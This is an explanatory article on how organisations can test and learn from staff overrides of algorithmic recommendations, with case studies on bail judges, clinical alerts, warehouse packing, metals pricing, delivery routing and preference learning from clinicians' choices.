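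A filter of this kind favours changes that the forecast already supports, so it could block a manager who has noticed a trend the forecast misses. The changes in the lower half did badly on average, but a few may have contained the knowledge the company most needed.

The experiments were also short. Managers often propose a discount because they expect a product to be left over, and two weeks of sales may not show what unsold coats cost at the end of the season. The car-parts trial ran for a year, so such effects had more time to appear.

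### Comparing bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city. The court's software scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

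A judge can override the software for two reasons. She may simply be stricter or more lenient than the people who set its threshold, or she may disagree about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about risk can show that she knows something the software doesn't. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The measure is

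ΔM = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The difference is zero for a judge who ranks risk in the same order as the algorithm but prefers a different threshold. It is negative for a judge who predicts misconduct better than the algorithm and positive for one who predicts it worse.

The court's records contain the misconduct rate for defendants the judge released but not for those the algorithm would have released, because the judge detained some of them. The crudest solution, assuming the best or the worst about all the detained defendants, gives a range too wide to be useful. If every one of them would have behaved well, 98% of the judges would do worse than the algorithm, and if every one would have misbehaved, none would.

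To reduce the problem of missing outcomes, the researchers relied on the judges' rota. Within a given shift and period, which judge a defendant got was nearly random, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. But they released different shares of them. Some released nearly everyone with a low score, so few outcomes were missing from those cases.

The method starts with all the defendants whose risk score is below some cut-off. Suppose, as an invented example, that one judge releases 80% of this group and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90%, and 13% commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court released the whole group, as an algorithm with that cut-off would. The real calculation fits a line to the data from all 62 judges. For the group that the software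 recommended releasing, the line reached 13.8% at a release rate of 100%.

The researchers then repeated the calculation for a series of cut-offs. This gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%, so they could look up its misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

Finally, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm and counted how many did better or worse. Some judges had handled at most a few hundred cases, so luck could make them look unusually good or bad. After correcting for this statistically, the researchers could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but they couldn't reliably tell whether any particular judge did.

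### What the bail results imply about overrides

According to these estimates, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error. The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, while the estimate for releasing everybody was 14.7%, which suggests that the people they detained were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released.

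The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. This result is more hopeful but less certain. The standard error is about six percentage points, so on that number alone it is possible that hardly any judges beat the algorithm. Some judges do seem to be more skilled than others, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for noise. But that doesn't necessarily mean the best judges are better than the algorithm.

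Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups and looked for the source of the difference. They put a judge in the low-skill group if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and in the high-skill group otherwise. This is a generous definition of high skill, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm.

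The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. To test whether the two groups used private information (information the algorithm lacked) differently, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from only the facts the algorithm had. Its predictions are roughly the decisions the judges would have made if they had applied their usual habits consistently and ignored everything else. The predicted decisions would have led to almost the same amount of misconduct for both groups, slightly more than under the algorithm. The high-skill judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' led to more. The researchers infer that the groups differed in how they used private information.

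The court gave all the judges a report that included facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless, had a telephone or showed signs of mental illness. The low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely than the high-skill judges to release defendants whom a court officer had linked to an aggravating risk, which did predict misconduct.

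Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

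These results show that it is risky to treat all the private information behind overrides as knowledge. If developers had trained a model on every judge's overrides equally, most of the examples would have come from judges whose overrides made decisions worse. Developers could not have used seniority to pick out the better judges, because years of experience did not predict performance. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

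The method assumes that the judges were trying to prevent the misconduct that the researchers measured. A judge who cared only about violent crime might look unskilled because she ignored missed court dates. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They also split the defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The high-skill judges tended to have smaller racial disparities too, so a concern for fairness is unlikely to explain the others' poor results. The version that Angelova and colleagues later published in the Review of Economic Studies has the same main findings.

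Results from another court were different. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) analysed an experiment that randomly determined whether a judge received a recommendation. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. This doesn't directly contradict the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, who held the release rate constant, because an algorithm can rank defendants well and still make many wrong decisions if its threshold is too strict or too lenient. The difference does mean that a finding about judges in one city, using one piece of software, is weak evidence about judges elsewhere.

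Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If so, many overrides may just be the decisions judges would have made without the software.

### What ordinary records can show

Many organisations can neither run an experiment nor rely on random assignment, but they can still learn something from their existing records if they draw only modest conclusions.

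*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a statistical test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. The test checks whether an expert's predictions still correlate with outcomes among cases with identical data. If a doctor assesses many pairs of patients with matching records and regularly gives a higher risk to the one in each pair who later does worse, she must be responding to something that isn't in the data. The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors' assessments of patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. They argue that an expert can be useful alongside a much more accurate algorithm, because the expert may be right about a few things the algorithm cannot detect.

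The test is harder to interpret when people act as well as predict, because the action can change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies a similar test to college advisers, who decided which students to help. If the students they helped got better grades than others with the same data, the advisers may have been good at spotting who would benefit, or they may have chosen students at random and the help worked equally well for everybody. The researchers therefore treat the result as necessary but not sufficient evidence of expertise. Overrides are also actions, so the same problem applies to them.

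Records are more useful for finding out where overrides tend to help. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, the accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe a car-parts retailer that sells nearly half a million parts but can fit only about 25,000 in a typical store. Software recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can override it. In the product category the researchers studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. The researchers judged that about four in five of these overrides (38% of all decisions) were probably mistakes. In another 10% of all decisions, the managers accepted a recommendation that they could have improved.

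The managers' overrides were more valuable where the software had little useful information. Managers were somewhat more likely to override recommendations for new parts and parts with volatile demand, and their judgement improved the stocking decisions in these cases. This is consistent with the experiments on growth-stage products. It also suggests that managers have some sense of when the software is weak, even though nobody gives them a measure of its accuracy.

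The managers did worse under pressure from store owners. The company owned some of the stores, and others had independent owners, who had to watch their cash and tended to see the software as a way of selling them more stock. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for both kinds of store, but only 7% of the overrides for company stores reduced the stock, compared with 37% for independent stores. Many of the parts the managers left out would probably have sold. A developer who trained a model on these records without knowing who owned each store could mistake the owners' caution for knowledge about demand.

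There are also theoretical reasons to expect overrides to help only in certain conditions. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a simple override in which a person puts a ceiling on the algorithm's output. For example, pricing software recommends that a petrol station charge $5.10 a gallon, but the manager won't go above $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. If the algorithm gets steadily closer to the best price as it receives more data, and the manager's rule doesn't improve, her ceiling usually has no benefit once there is enough data. It can still help if the software doesn't account for competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or uses data that contain errors. More data alone won't fix these faults, so the ceiling may remain useful for a long time.

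Profit is not always the right measure of an override. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined interviews with an analysis of almost one million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe. They found that the bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately, partly because of what they saw and sensed on the spot, which the system did not take into account. This is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. But the bakers also acted on motives that mattered to them as craftspeople and made little economic sense. A baker might, for instance, make more of a difficult loaf than she expects to sell because she thinks a proper bakery should have it. A chain that judged her only by sales and waste would record this as a forecasting error. An organisation therefore has to decide which aims it accepts as legitimate before it tests whether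 overrides work.

### Choosing a design

The choice of test depends mainly on whether the organisation can ignore an override without wronging anyone. If it can, as with most prices and stock levels, it should run an experiment in which it records every override but carries out only a random selection. If one case can affect another, as when shoppers switch between similar boots, it should randomise whole groups of products or stores. The test should last long enough for delayed costs, such as unsold stock, to appear. Managers should decide in advance which cases to analyse separately, starting with new products and important ones, because the average result may hide overrides worth keeping.

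An experiment to test whether rejections contain knowledge has to vary whether the override takes effect. Randomly withholding recommendations from some users tests whether the advice changes decisions, which is more useful for monitoring a system already in use. Comparing two versions of the software, as Alibaba did with its packing algorithm, tests whether a redesign works.

In medicine or criminal justice, ignoring an override could be dangerous or unlawful. The organisation can instead compare its staff as Angelova and colleagues compared judges, provided that cases reach staff more or less at random and the staff share an aim that the organisation can measure. Staff must also vary enough in how often they choose each option, and preferably some should choose the one with observable outcomes nearly every time. An emergency department where patients see whichever doctor is free might qualify.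 The comparison would not work in a clinic that sends its most difficult patients to its most experienced doctor, because her results would reflect the patients as well as her skill.

If neither design is possible, the organisation can compare cases that look the same to the software and check whether staff judgements still correlate with the outcomes. If they do, specialists should examine those cases to find out what the staff noticed. This result alone is too weak to justify retraining the software to imitate the staff.

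## Turning rejections into better rules and algorithms

With enough override records, a developer can train a model to predict what staff will do in the next case. The organisation can use the predictions to repair a faulty rule, plan around changes that staff will make anyway, or automate some of their decisions. But some of the predicted decisions may be mistakes, so the organisation needs a way to keep those out of the improved system.

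### Repairing alerts at Vanderbilt

One safeguard is to let the model propose changes and have specialists decide on them. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tried this with alerts from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The same group tested GPT-4 on override comments, but this study used only users' actions. In 2019 and 2020, users responded to 2,991,823 alerts of 139 kinds and accepted 12.3% of them. For each alert, the researchers collected 2,689 facts available to the software before the alert appeared, such as the patient's age, diagnoses and laboratory results.

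They first trained a model to predict whether the user would accept the alert. Given one accepted alert and one dismissed alert, the best model gives the accepted one the higher score about 92% of the time. Its accuracy of 91.2% is less remarkable, because a model that always predicted dismissal would be right about 88% of the time.

A hospital can't work out what to change from a prediction alone, so the researchers then used three techniques that extract if-then rules from such models. One rule was that users were likely to dismiss a warning against giving NSAIDs (painkillers such as ibuprofen) to pregnant women if the patient was on the postpartum ward. Women on that ward have already given birth, so the sensible change is to stop showing the warning there.

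With thousands of facts to search, software will also find rules that hold only by chance. Liu and colleagues kept a rule only if users had dismissed more than 98% of the alerts it covered and if it would remove less than 40% of an alert's appearances. They also calculated how likely it was that the true acceptance rate was below a low limit, such as 2%. If users have dismissed *a* alerts and accepted *b*, and all acceptance rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the true rate follows the distribution

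Beta(1 + b, 1 + a)

In the researchers' example, a reminder about breast cancer screening appears for 1,000 hospice patients and clinicians accept it 16 times. The observed acceptance rate is 1.6%, and the formula gives a 78% probability that the true rate is no higher than 2%. If the reminder had appeared only ten times and clinicians had dismissed it every time, that probability would be only about 20%. The researchers required a probability above 50% before changing an alert, so a handful of dismissals was not enough.

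This left 1,727 suggestions. The researchers compared them with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts and found that 76 matched, fully or partly, changes that staff had already made. In interviews, clinicians approved another 20, bringing the number of helpful suggestions to 96, or 5.6% of the total. Together they would have prevented 278,807 alerts, 9.3% of those in the data.

The 5.6% probably understates how many suggestions were sound. By 2023 the hospital had retired the alerts addressed by 425 of the suggestions, and another 277 described situations in which the alert no longer appeared. Some suggestions had the same effect as an existing change but were hard to recognise as a match. For instance, the model proposed not showing an alert about eye examinations for premature babies when the reason for the visit was "Return". The hospital had excluded all outpatients, and for this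 alert only outpatients had "Return" as the reason.

The 9.3% also needs some qualification, because about 92% of the prevented alerts came from just two reminders. One was to confirm that a patient in transit had reached his bed, and the other was to finish reviewing the medicines a patient took at home. Fewer reminders of this kind would save staff a lot of clicking, but most of the hospital's alerts would have stayed the same.

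Staff had found most of the helpful changes themselves, so the method's main advantage may be speed. One of the model's suggestions was to stop showing an alert about shared care plans when a user was only writing documentation. Vanderbilt made that change in March 2023, more than two years after the study's data ended. Vanderbilt had spent six months of 2020 reviewing its alerts with 28 clinicians, so a hospital that rarely reviews its alerts might gain more from the method.

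Occasionally the model found something the staff had missed. One alert helps doctors use genetic data to choose a starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model suggested turning the alert off in the clinic that monitors patients on blood thinners. Clinicians agreed, because almost none of the patients there were new to warfarin and the clinic could set the dose from their past blood tests.

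### When everyone dismisses a correct warning

Other suggestions would have been dangerous. One alert tells clinicians to assess a patient immediately when a screening questionnaire indicates suicidal thoughts. The model proposed turning it off for clinicians whose main department was a behavioural health consultation service. The suggestion passed the researchers' filter, so clinicians must have dismissed the alerts it covered more than 98% of the time. But the clinicians who reviewed the suggestion said that a colleague's department did not affect whether the alert was appropriate, and that the dismissals might be a reason to retrain the staff.

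The model also proposed that nurses based at an adult hospital stop receiving a reminder to record children's weight. Nurses who seldom treat children may need that reminder most, and the reviewer again suggested training. Both times the pattern in the data was real, but it reflected a problem with how staff responded to the alert, which changing the alert could not fix.

Some disagreements had little to do with whether an alert was medically useful. The model suggested not reminding clinicians to offer naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, when they were only refilling a prescription. The hospital's committee had mixed opinions but kept the reminder because Tennessee law strongly encourages naloxone prescribing. A model trained on clicks has no information about the law unless somebody adds it.

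Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that the 96 changes would have cut interruptions "while maintaining patient safety". That goes further than the study, which compared suggestions with past changes and clinicians' opinions but did not follow any patients. Liu and colleagues say the effect on patients is unknown.

### Hiding alerts that doctors would ignore

A quicker approach is to skip the review and use the model to determine, case by case, whether to show an alert. Researchers at Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group, explored this for duplicate-test alerts, which appear when a clinician orders a laboratory test the patient has recently had and recommend cancelling it. They trained a model on 60,399 of these alerts from eight hospitals. They estimated that it could have hidden more than 1,900 alerts while leading to fewer than 200 additional duplicate tests.

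The model had learnt that clinicians were less likely to cancel a test if the previous result had been abnormal, which makes medical sense because a doctor may well want to repeat such a test. Clinicians were also less likely to cancel an order they had placed outside a visit, for instance during a phone call. There is no obvious medical reason for that, and they may have been busy. A model that predicts behaviour is more likely to hide the alert in both cases.

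The estimate of 200 tests has the same weakness, because it counts only tests that clinicians would have cancelled if they had seen the alert. When a clinician ignored a correct alert, the calculation counts hiding it as a success. Liu and colleagues had earlier built a filter for medication alerts that could hide 54.1% of them while missing only 0.9% of those that users accepted. This is a good result if users accept the right alerts, but the filter provides no way to check whether they do.

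Such filters are defensible because hiding a warning that a doctor is certain to ignore saves her an interruption and changes nothing for that patient. She may then pay more attention to the warnings that remain. But the hospital loses the chance to notice that she keeps ignoring a correct warning. At Vanderbilt, reviewers who saw the proposal about the suicide alert considered retraining the staff. A filter trained on the same clicks could have silenced the alert in that department without anybody noticing. If the filter also takes account of each clinician's habits, the most careless clinicians will get the fewest warnings.

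A filter of this kind also makes the usual statistics look better. It removes alerts that doctors would have overridden, so the override rate falls even if doctors make the same decisions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cautions that doctors base many overrides on clinical knowledge missing from the structured record, so a lower override rate need not mean fewer inappropriate overrides.

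Wrongly hiding a duplicate-test alert usually leads to an unnecessary blood sample, which a hospital might accept in exchange for fewer interruptions. For alerts about drug allergies or suicide risk, turning the model's findings into written rules that a specialist can reject would be much safer.

### Planning for packers' changes at Alibaba

Mistakes in a warehouse are less serious and the results are visible within minutes, so a company can act on predicted overrides and then measure whether the change helped. Alibaba's packing algorithm specifies which items go in which box and in what order, and is designed to waste as little space as possible. When packers override it, they typically switch to a larger box, which takes extra time and uses more cardboard.

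*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* distinguishes two kinds of departure from an algorithm's packing instructions. In an information deviation, the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a vase needs padding, and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the algorithm's solution may be good, but the packer is unable or unwilling to carry it out precisely. For example, a computer can easily calculate how to fit six awkward objects into a box with almost no spare room, but a packer may struggle to arrange them that way.

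The researchers trained a model to predict which packages the packer was likely to move to a larger box. They then built a new version of the packing algorithm that changes its instructions for those packages in advance. If the model predicts that the packer will reject a small box, the new algorithm can recommend a larger one from the start, so she doesn't have to switch boxes.

Alibaba tested this in a large field experiment that randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. The researchers compared the targeted packages, those for which the model predicted a switch.

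| Targeted packages | Original algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Packer switched to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | – | 4.5% shorter |

Packers depart from the original instructions for only 5.8% of all packages but did so for 29.5% of the targeted ones, so the model was good at finding difficult packages. The new instructions eliminated about a fifth of the switches. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence than the calculations about alerts, which estimate what would have happened if a hospital had made the changes. But packers still switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages, and the 4.5% saving applies only to targeted packages.

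The trial shows that the new algorithm works, but not that the packers were right. If a packer rejects a box because the vase needs padding, planning for a larger box uses her knowledge. If she rejects it because the arrangement is too fiddly, planning for a larger box only avoids an impractical arrangement. The company saves time either way, though it still pays for the extra cardboard. For complexity deviations like the second, a clearer diagram or some practice might save both time and cardboard. It would therefore be useful to know which reason is more common for a given product, even when the algorithm can predict the switch without that information.

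### Why a model of a person can beat that person

Hospitals and warehouses used predicted overrides to adjust a system that already made recommendations. A developer can also build a system from an expert's past decisions. *Judgmental bootstrapping*, a method associated with the psychologist Robyn Dawes, does this with a simple statistical model. The developer takes many of the expert's decisions, lists the facts she had each time, and estimates how much weight she gave to each fact. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes of those decisions, so the model learns only what the expert tends to decide. It then applies the same weights to new cases.

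Karlinsky Shichor (2018), in *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, describes early studies which found that such a model can outperform the expert, even though it is built only from her judgments and usually uses less information than she has. Dawes reported in 1971 that a simple formula predicted graduate students' later ratings better than the admissions committee did. The formula used the same three facts as the committee: the applicant's test scores, grades and undergraduate college. In another study from that year, students forecast the grades of first-year graduate students from ten facts in their records. A model fitted to these forecasts was more accurate than the forecasts themselves.

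The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A salesperson who normally aims for a margin of 40% may settle for 36% after a good morning and insist on 44% after a bad one. A model of her pricing sets a 40% margin every time. If her mornings have nothing to do with the client, the model's price will usually be better.

The argument can be made precise. Let *j* be the expert's judgement, *m* the part of it that the model reproduces and *e* the rest, so that

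j = m + e

Let *y* be the right answer. If *e* is pure noise, unrelated to *y*, then *m* contains everything useful in the judgement. It also varies less than *j* does, because the noise is gone. The correlation with the right answer therefore rises:

corr(m, y) = corr(j, y) × sd(j) / sd(m)

Here sd is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the judgements vary. Suppose the model explains 67% of the variance in an expert's decisions. Then sd(m) is about 0.82 times sd(j), and the model's correlation with the right answer is about 22% higher than the expert's.

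The result depends on *e* being noise. If the expert departs from her usual policy because she has private information, the model discards that information along with the noise. In the same example, the model still outperforms the expert as long as the covariance of *e* with the right answer is less than about 22% of the covariance of *m* with it. Above that level, the expert outperforms the model because the information in her exceptions outweighs the noise.

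The bail study by Angelova and colleagues found that, in one court, low-skill judges did worse than models of their own decisions, while high-skill judges did better. If the court replaced all of its judges with such models, it would improve on most of the judges but lose what the best ones know.

A model of this kind also repeats every error the expert makes consistently. If a salesperson always charges too little for small orders, her model will too. Removing the noise from her prices can raise profits, because steadier prices are usually better, but it doesn't correct those errors.

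### A pricing experiment with salespeople

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tested the idea at an American metals retailer that sells aluminium to machine shops and small manufacturers. The company has no price list. Its 17 salespeople decide what to charge for each item in each quote, often after a phone call with the client in which they might learn that the order is urgent.

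The researchers had 139,869 of these decisions, made over 16 months. They built a separate model of each salesperson from the facts on her screen, including the cost of the metal, the weight of the order, whether the piece needed cutting, and the client's identity and buying history. A single model fitted to all the salespeople explained 67.1% of the variation in their margins, after a standard mathematical transformation. The researchers modeled the salespeople because calculating the most profitable price directly would have required strong assumptions about demand and competition. They also thought salespeople would accept a model of their own expertise more easily than a black box.

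The experiment lasted eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. The salesperson first entered her own price, without knowing whether she would get advice. The company then randomly selected about 60% of the quotes, for which she received an email with the price her model would have set. She could accept it, keep her own price or choose another. For the rest, she received a similar email without the model's price, so that any benefit from taking a second look would appear in both groups. The experiment also recorded her price before she saw any recommendation, and most override records lack this information.

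Average gross profit per item was $105.11 with the advice and $94.16 without it, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the advice had no effect. The extra profit came from more sales. Clients bought 50.2% of the items in quotes with advice and 43.3% of those in quotes without it, while the profit on each completed sale hardly changed.

Part of the benefit seems to have come from steadier prices. Salespeople tended to cut their margins the day after they had sold a lot, and the advice offset most of this. They were also less willing to follow the advice after a successful day, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overconfidence. Many salespeople said that the tool might help their colleagues but that their own clients were different.

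The size of the effect is uncertain. Salespeople moved their price towards the model's in 19.5% of cases with advice and in 14.1% of cases when they simply reconsidered without it, so the advice appears to have changed only a small share of prices. Clients also bought more often in the advice group when the salesperson had kept her original price (51.9%, compared with 45.4% without advice), even though the advice cannot have changed the price of those items. The difference might be due to which prices salespeople chose to keep, to changes in other items in the same quote, or to chance. A longer experiment would help to settle this.

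The salespeople's strongest disagreements may reveal private information. Sometimes a salesperson saw the model's advice and moved her price in the opposite direction. When she raised a price the model had advised lowering, clients bought 52% of the time, compared with 26% for similar changes without advice. These figures come from only 44 and 42 items, which the salespeople chose, so the researchers' explanation is tentative. They compare these items to what the psychologist Paul Meehl called broken-leg cases. A model may predict very well whether a man goes to the cinema on a given evening, but it fails if he broke his leg that morning and the model has no data on the injury.

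Since a model does best on ordinary quotes and a person may do better on odd ones, the company could divide the work between them. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated this with an estimate of how clients respond to prices. Compared with the salespeople's prices, expected profit would have been 4.9% higher if the models had priced every quote, and 7.8% higher if software had sent each quote to the model or the salesperson, whichever was likely to earn more. The software mostly left salespeople the complex quotes, such as those with many items or with metal that needed processing.

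This simulation assumes that the salespeople would price the complex quotes just as well after they had stopped pricing the simple ones. The experiment could not test this assumption, because the salespeople priced every quote themselves before seeing any advice. Their first prices came no closer to the model's over the eight days, so they didn't learn consistency from the model, at least in so short a time.

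In her dissertation, Karlinsky Shichor found that combining the models of several salespeople worked better than using even the best single one. Salespeople develop expertise in particular clients and products, and a combination can draw on more of it. She also tried more complicated machine-learning models, but the simple ones performed well in comparison.

### Learning routes from Amazon's drivers

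Delivery drivers know a lot that would be hard to fit into ten or twenty columns of data. According to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, they know which roads are difficult in heavy traffic, where it is easy to park and which stops they can conveniently serve together. Drivers often depart from their computed routes for such reasons. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition to build route-planning software that would learn from what drivers actually did.

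*2021 Amazon last mile routing research challenge* (Merchan, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Contestants received 6,112 of them, with an average of 148 stops each. Amazon kept the others for the final test, in which the contestants' software had to predict the order of the stops.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, calculated the fastest possible route for 1,107 of the trips that Amazon had rated as high quality. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer on average, about 204 minutes of estimated travel time instead of 181. Cook and colleagues thought the drivers were probably dealing with things that the travel times leave out, rather than wasting 23 minutes, and treated the calculated route only as a starting point.

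Their software searches for a short route that also follows the habits they had found in past routes. For each candidate route *T*, it calculates

v(T) = 1500 × pen(T) + len(T)

where len(T) is the travel time in seconds and pen(T) measures how far the route breaks the rules derived from those habits. It keeps the route with the lowest total. With this weighting, one unit of penalty counts as much as 25 minutes of driving. The advantage over a pure machine-learning model is that a planner can read the rules, and can remove one that turns out to be a bad habit.

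The organisers scored each prediction by how much it differed from the driver's route, with 0 for a perfect match. *Just Passing Through*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun's web page about the competition, lists the top scores as 0.0248, 0.0353 and 0.0391. Their own entry won by a clear margin, using largely traditional optimisation. A team from Amazon Web Services later scored 0.0374, close to the second-placed entry. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's method, in which a learned model orders the delivery zones and a conventional solver arranges the stops within each zone.

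The order of the zones mattered far more than anything else. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), by the MIT team that came second, explains that drivers usually finish all the deliveries in one zone before moving to the next. The team found that putting the zones in the right order and shuffling the stops within each zone at random would give an average score of around 0.02. That is slightly better than the winning score, although the team did not calculate it on the final test routes.

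This makes it doubtful how much the entries learnt from the drivers themselves. Amazon did not release the planned routes it had given the drivers, so nobody outside the company could see where a driver had overridden the plan. Cook and colleagues suspect that Amazon's algorithms set the overall shape of the routes and that the drivers made local adjustments. If so, a team could do very well by reconstructing what Amazon's software already did. The drivers' knowledge of parking and awkward roads would lie mainly in the small adjustments, which had less effect on the score.

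The score also measured only how closely the software imitated drivers. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the competition ignored the total cost of the route, one of the delivery industry's main concerns. A method that copied a driver's pointless detour would score better than one that avoided it. To find out whether the learned routes are an improvement, Amazon would have to give them to drivers and measure how long the deliveries take and how often the drivers still change the order.

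### When each method fits

Looking for rules that specialists can review is the best choice when the system already runs on written rules and a mistake could hurt someone. It requires many dismissal records, which a rare alert may never collect, and specialists with time to read a long list of mostly unhelpful suggested rules. Free-text comments can help them understand why users dismissed an alert in a particular situation. Because staff can only dismiss alerts that appear, the records can help identify unnecessary alerts but not missing ones.

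If decisions are frequent and easy to reverse, and the results are quick to measure, it makes sense to plan for the overrides and test the new plan in a randomised trial, as Alibaba did. The developer can then find out whether the new plan saves time without knowing the reason for each override. But the system may adapt to a problem the organisation could have solved, such as confusing instructions or too little training, so the organisation should look at why people depart from the plan before it makes the change permanent.

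A model of the expert is most useful where the right answer is hard to calculate directly and experts decide sensibly on average but not consistently. Most of the relevant facts must also be in the data. The organisation should leave unusual cases to people and investigate the cases where the expert and the model disagree. Some disagreements will be lapses by the expert, and others will be "broken legs", where she knew a relevant fact that the model lacked. When the same kind of fact keeps turning up, the organisation can start recording it, for instance by adding a box for urgent orders to the screen where salespeople enter their quotes.

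## Training a model on rejections as preferences

The models that priced metal for the salespeople predict what an expert would do. *Preference learning* uses similar records to estimate how good each option is. The developer assumes that people usually choose the better of two options and infers a score for each option from their choices. The software can then recommend the option with the highest score. Chatbot developers already use this method, and Singh and colleagues propose applying it to clinicians' overrides.

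### From a rejection to a score

In the heart failure example, the clinician's decision to refer the patient gives the developer a preference pair that ranks referral above the SGLT2 inhibitor.

The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R(r) be the score of the recommended action and R(a′) the score of the action the clinician took. The probability that a clinician prefers a′ to r is

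P(a′ preferred to r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = R(a′) − R(r)

The probability depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being the clinician's choice. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

The developer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70% of clinicians refer this kind of patient and 30% start the drug, the best-fitting score for referral is 0.85 points higher than the score for the drug. A real system would train a model to calculate the score from the patient's data, the proposed action and the organisational context, instead of keeping a separate score for every action. The model could then also score combinations that are not in the records.

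When someone accepts a recommendation, the alternative isn't visible. Singh and colleagues treat the acceptance as a preference for the recommendation over a default, which is what would have happened without the software. Someone has to choose that default, and the choice can change the result.

### How this differs from training a chatbot

Preference learning became common through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its three usual stages. Developers first train a language model on good human-written answers. They then show people pairs of answers and use their choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. In one pair from the survey, a user asked who was president of South Africa and preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma.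 Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the adjusted model might otherwise find answers that score well without being good.

Overrides can supply the choices for the second stage. Singh and colleagues replace the third stage with a simpler step, in which their software scores the candidate actions and recommends the one with the highest score.

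A clinician's override has some advantages over an annotator's choice between two answers. The clinician comes up with the alternative, so the override may teach the software an option it would never have proposed. The clinician also knows the patient, and the override can later be checked against the patient's health, which isn't possible with an annotator's stated preference.

However, an annotator sees both answers side by side, while a clinician compares the recommendation with whatever alternatives she thinks of. The annotator usually has nothing to gain from either answer, whereas the clinician has to do the extra work and may get the blame if the treatment goes wrong. Chatbot developers can also choose the pairs most useful for training the reward model, but a hospital gets overrides only of treatments its software still recommends.

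### What a modification adds

If a clinician simply rejects a recommendation for 20 mg of a blood pressure drug, the developer has to guess which of all the other treatments she would have preferred. The developer learns more if she changes the dose to 10 mg, and could then lower the recommended dose for similar patients without changing the drug.

Singh and colleagues compare the difference between the two actions to a gradient, which shows which direction to move. The comparison works well for doses and dates. It's harder to apply when the clinician replaces one drug with another, because there may be no scale for measuring the change.

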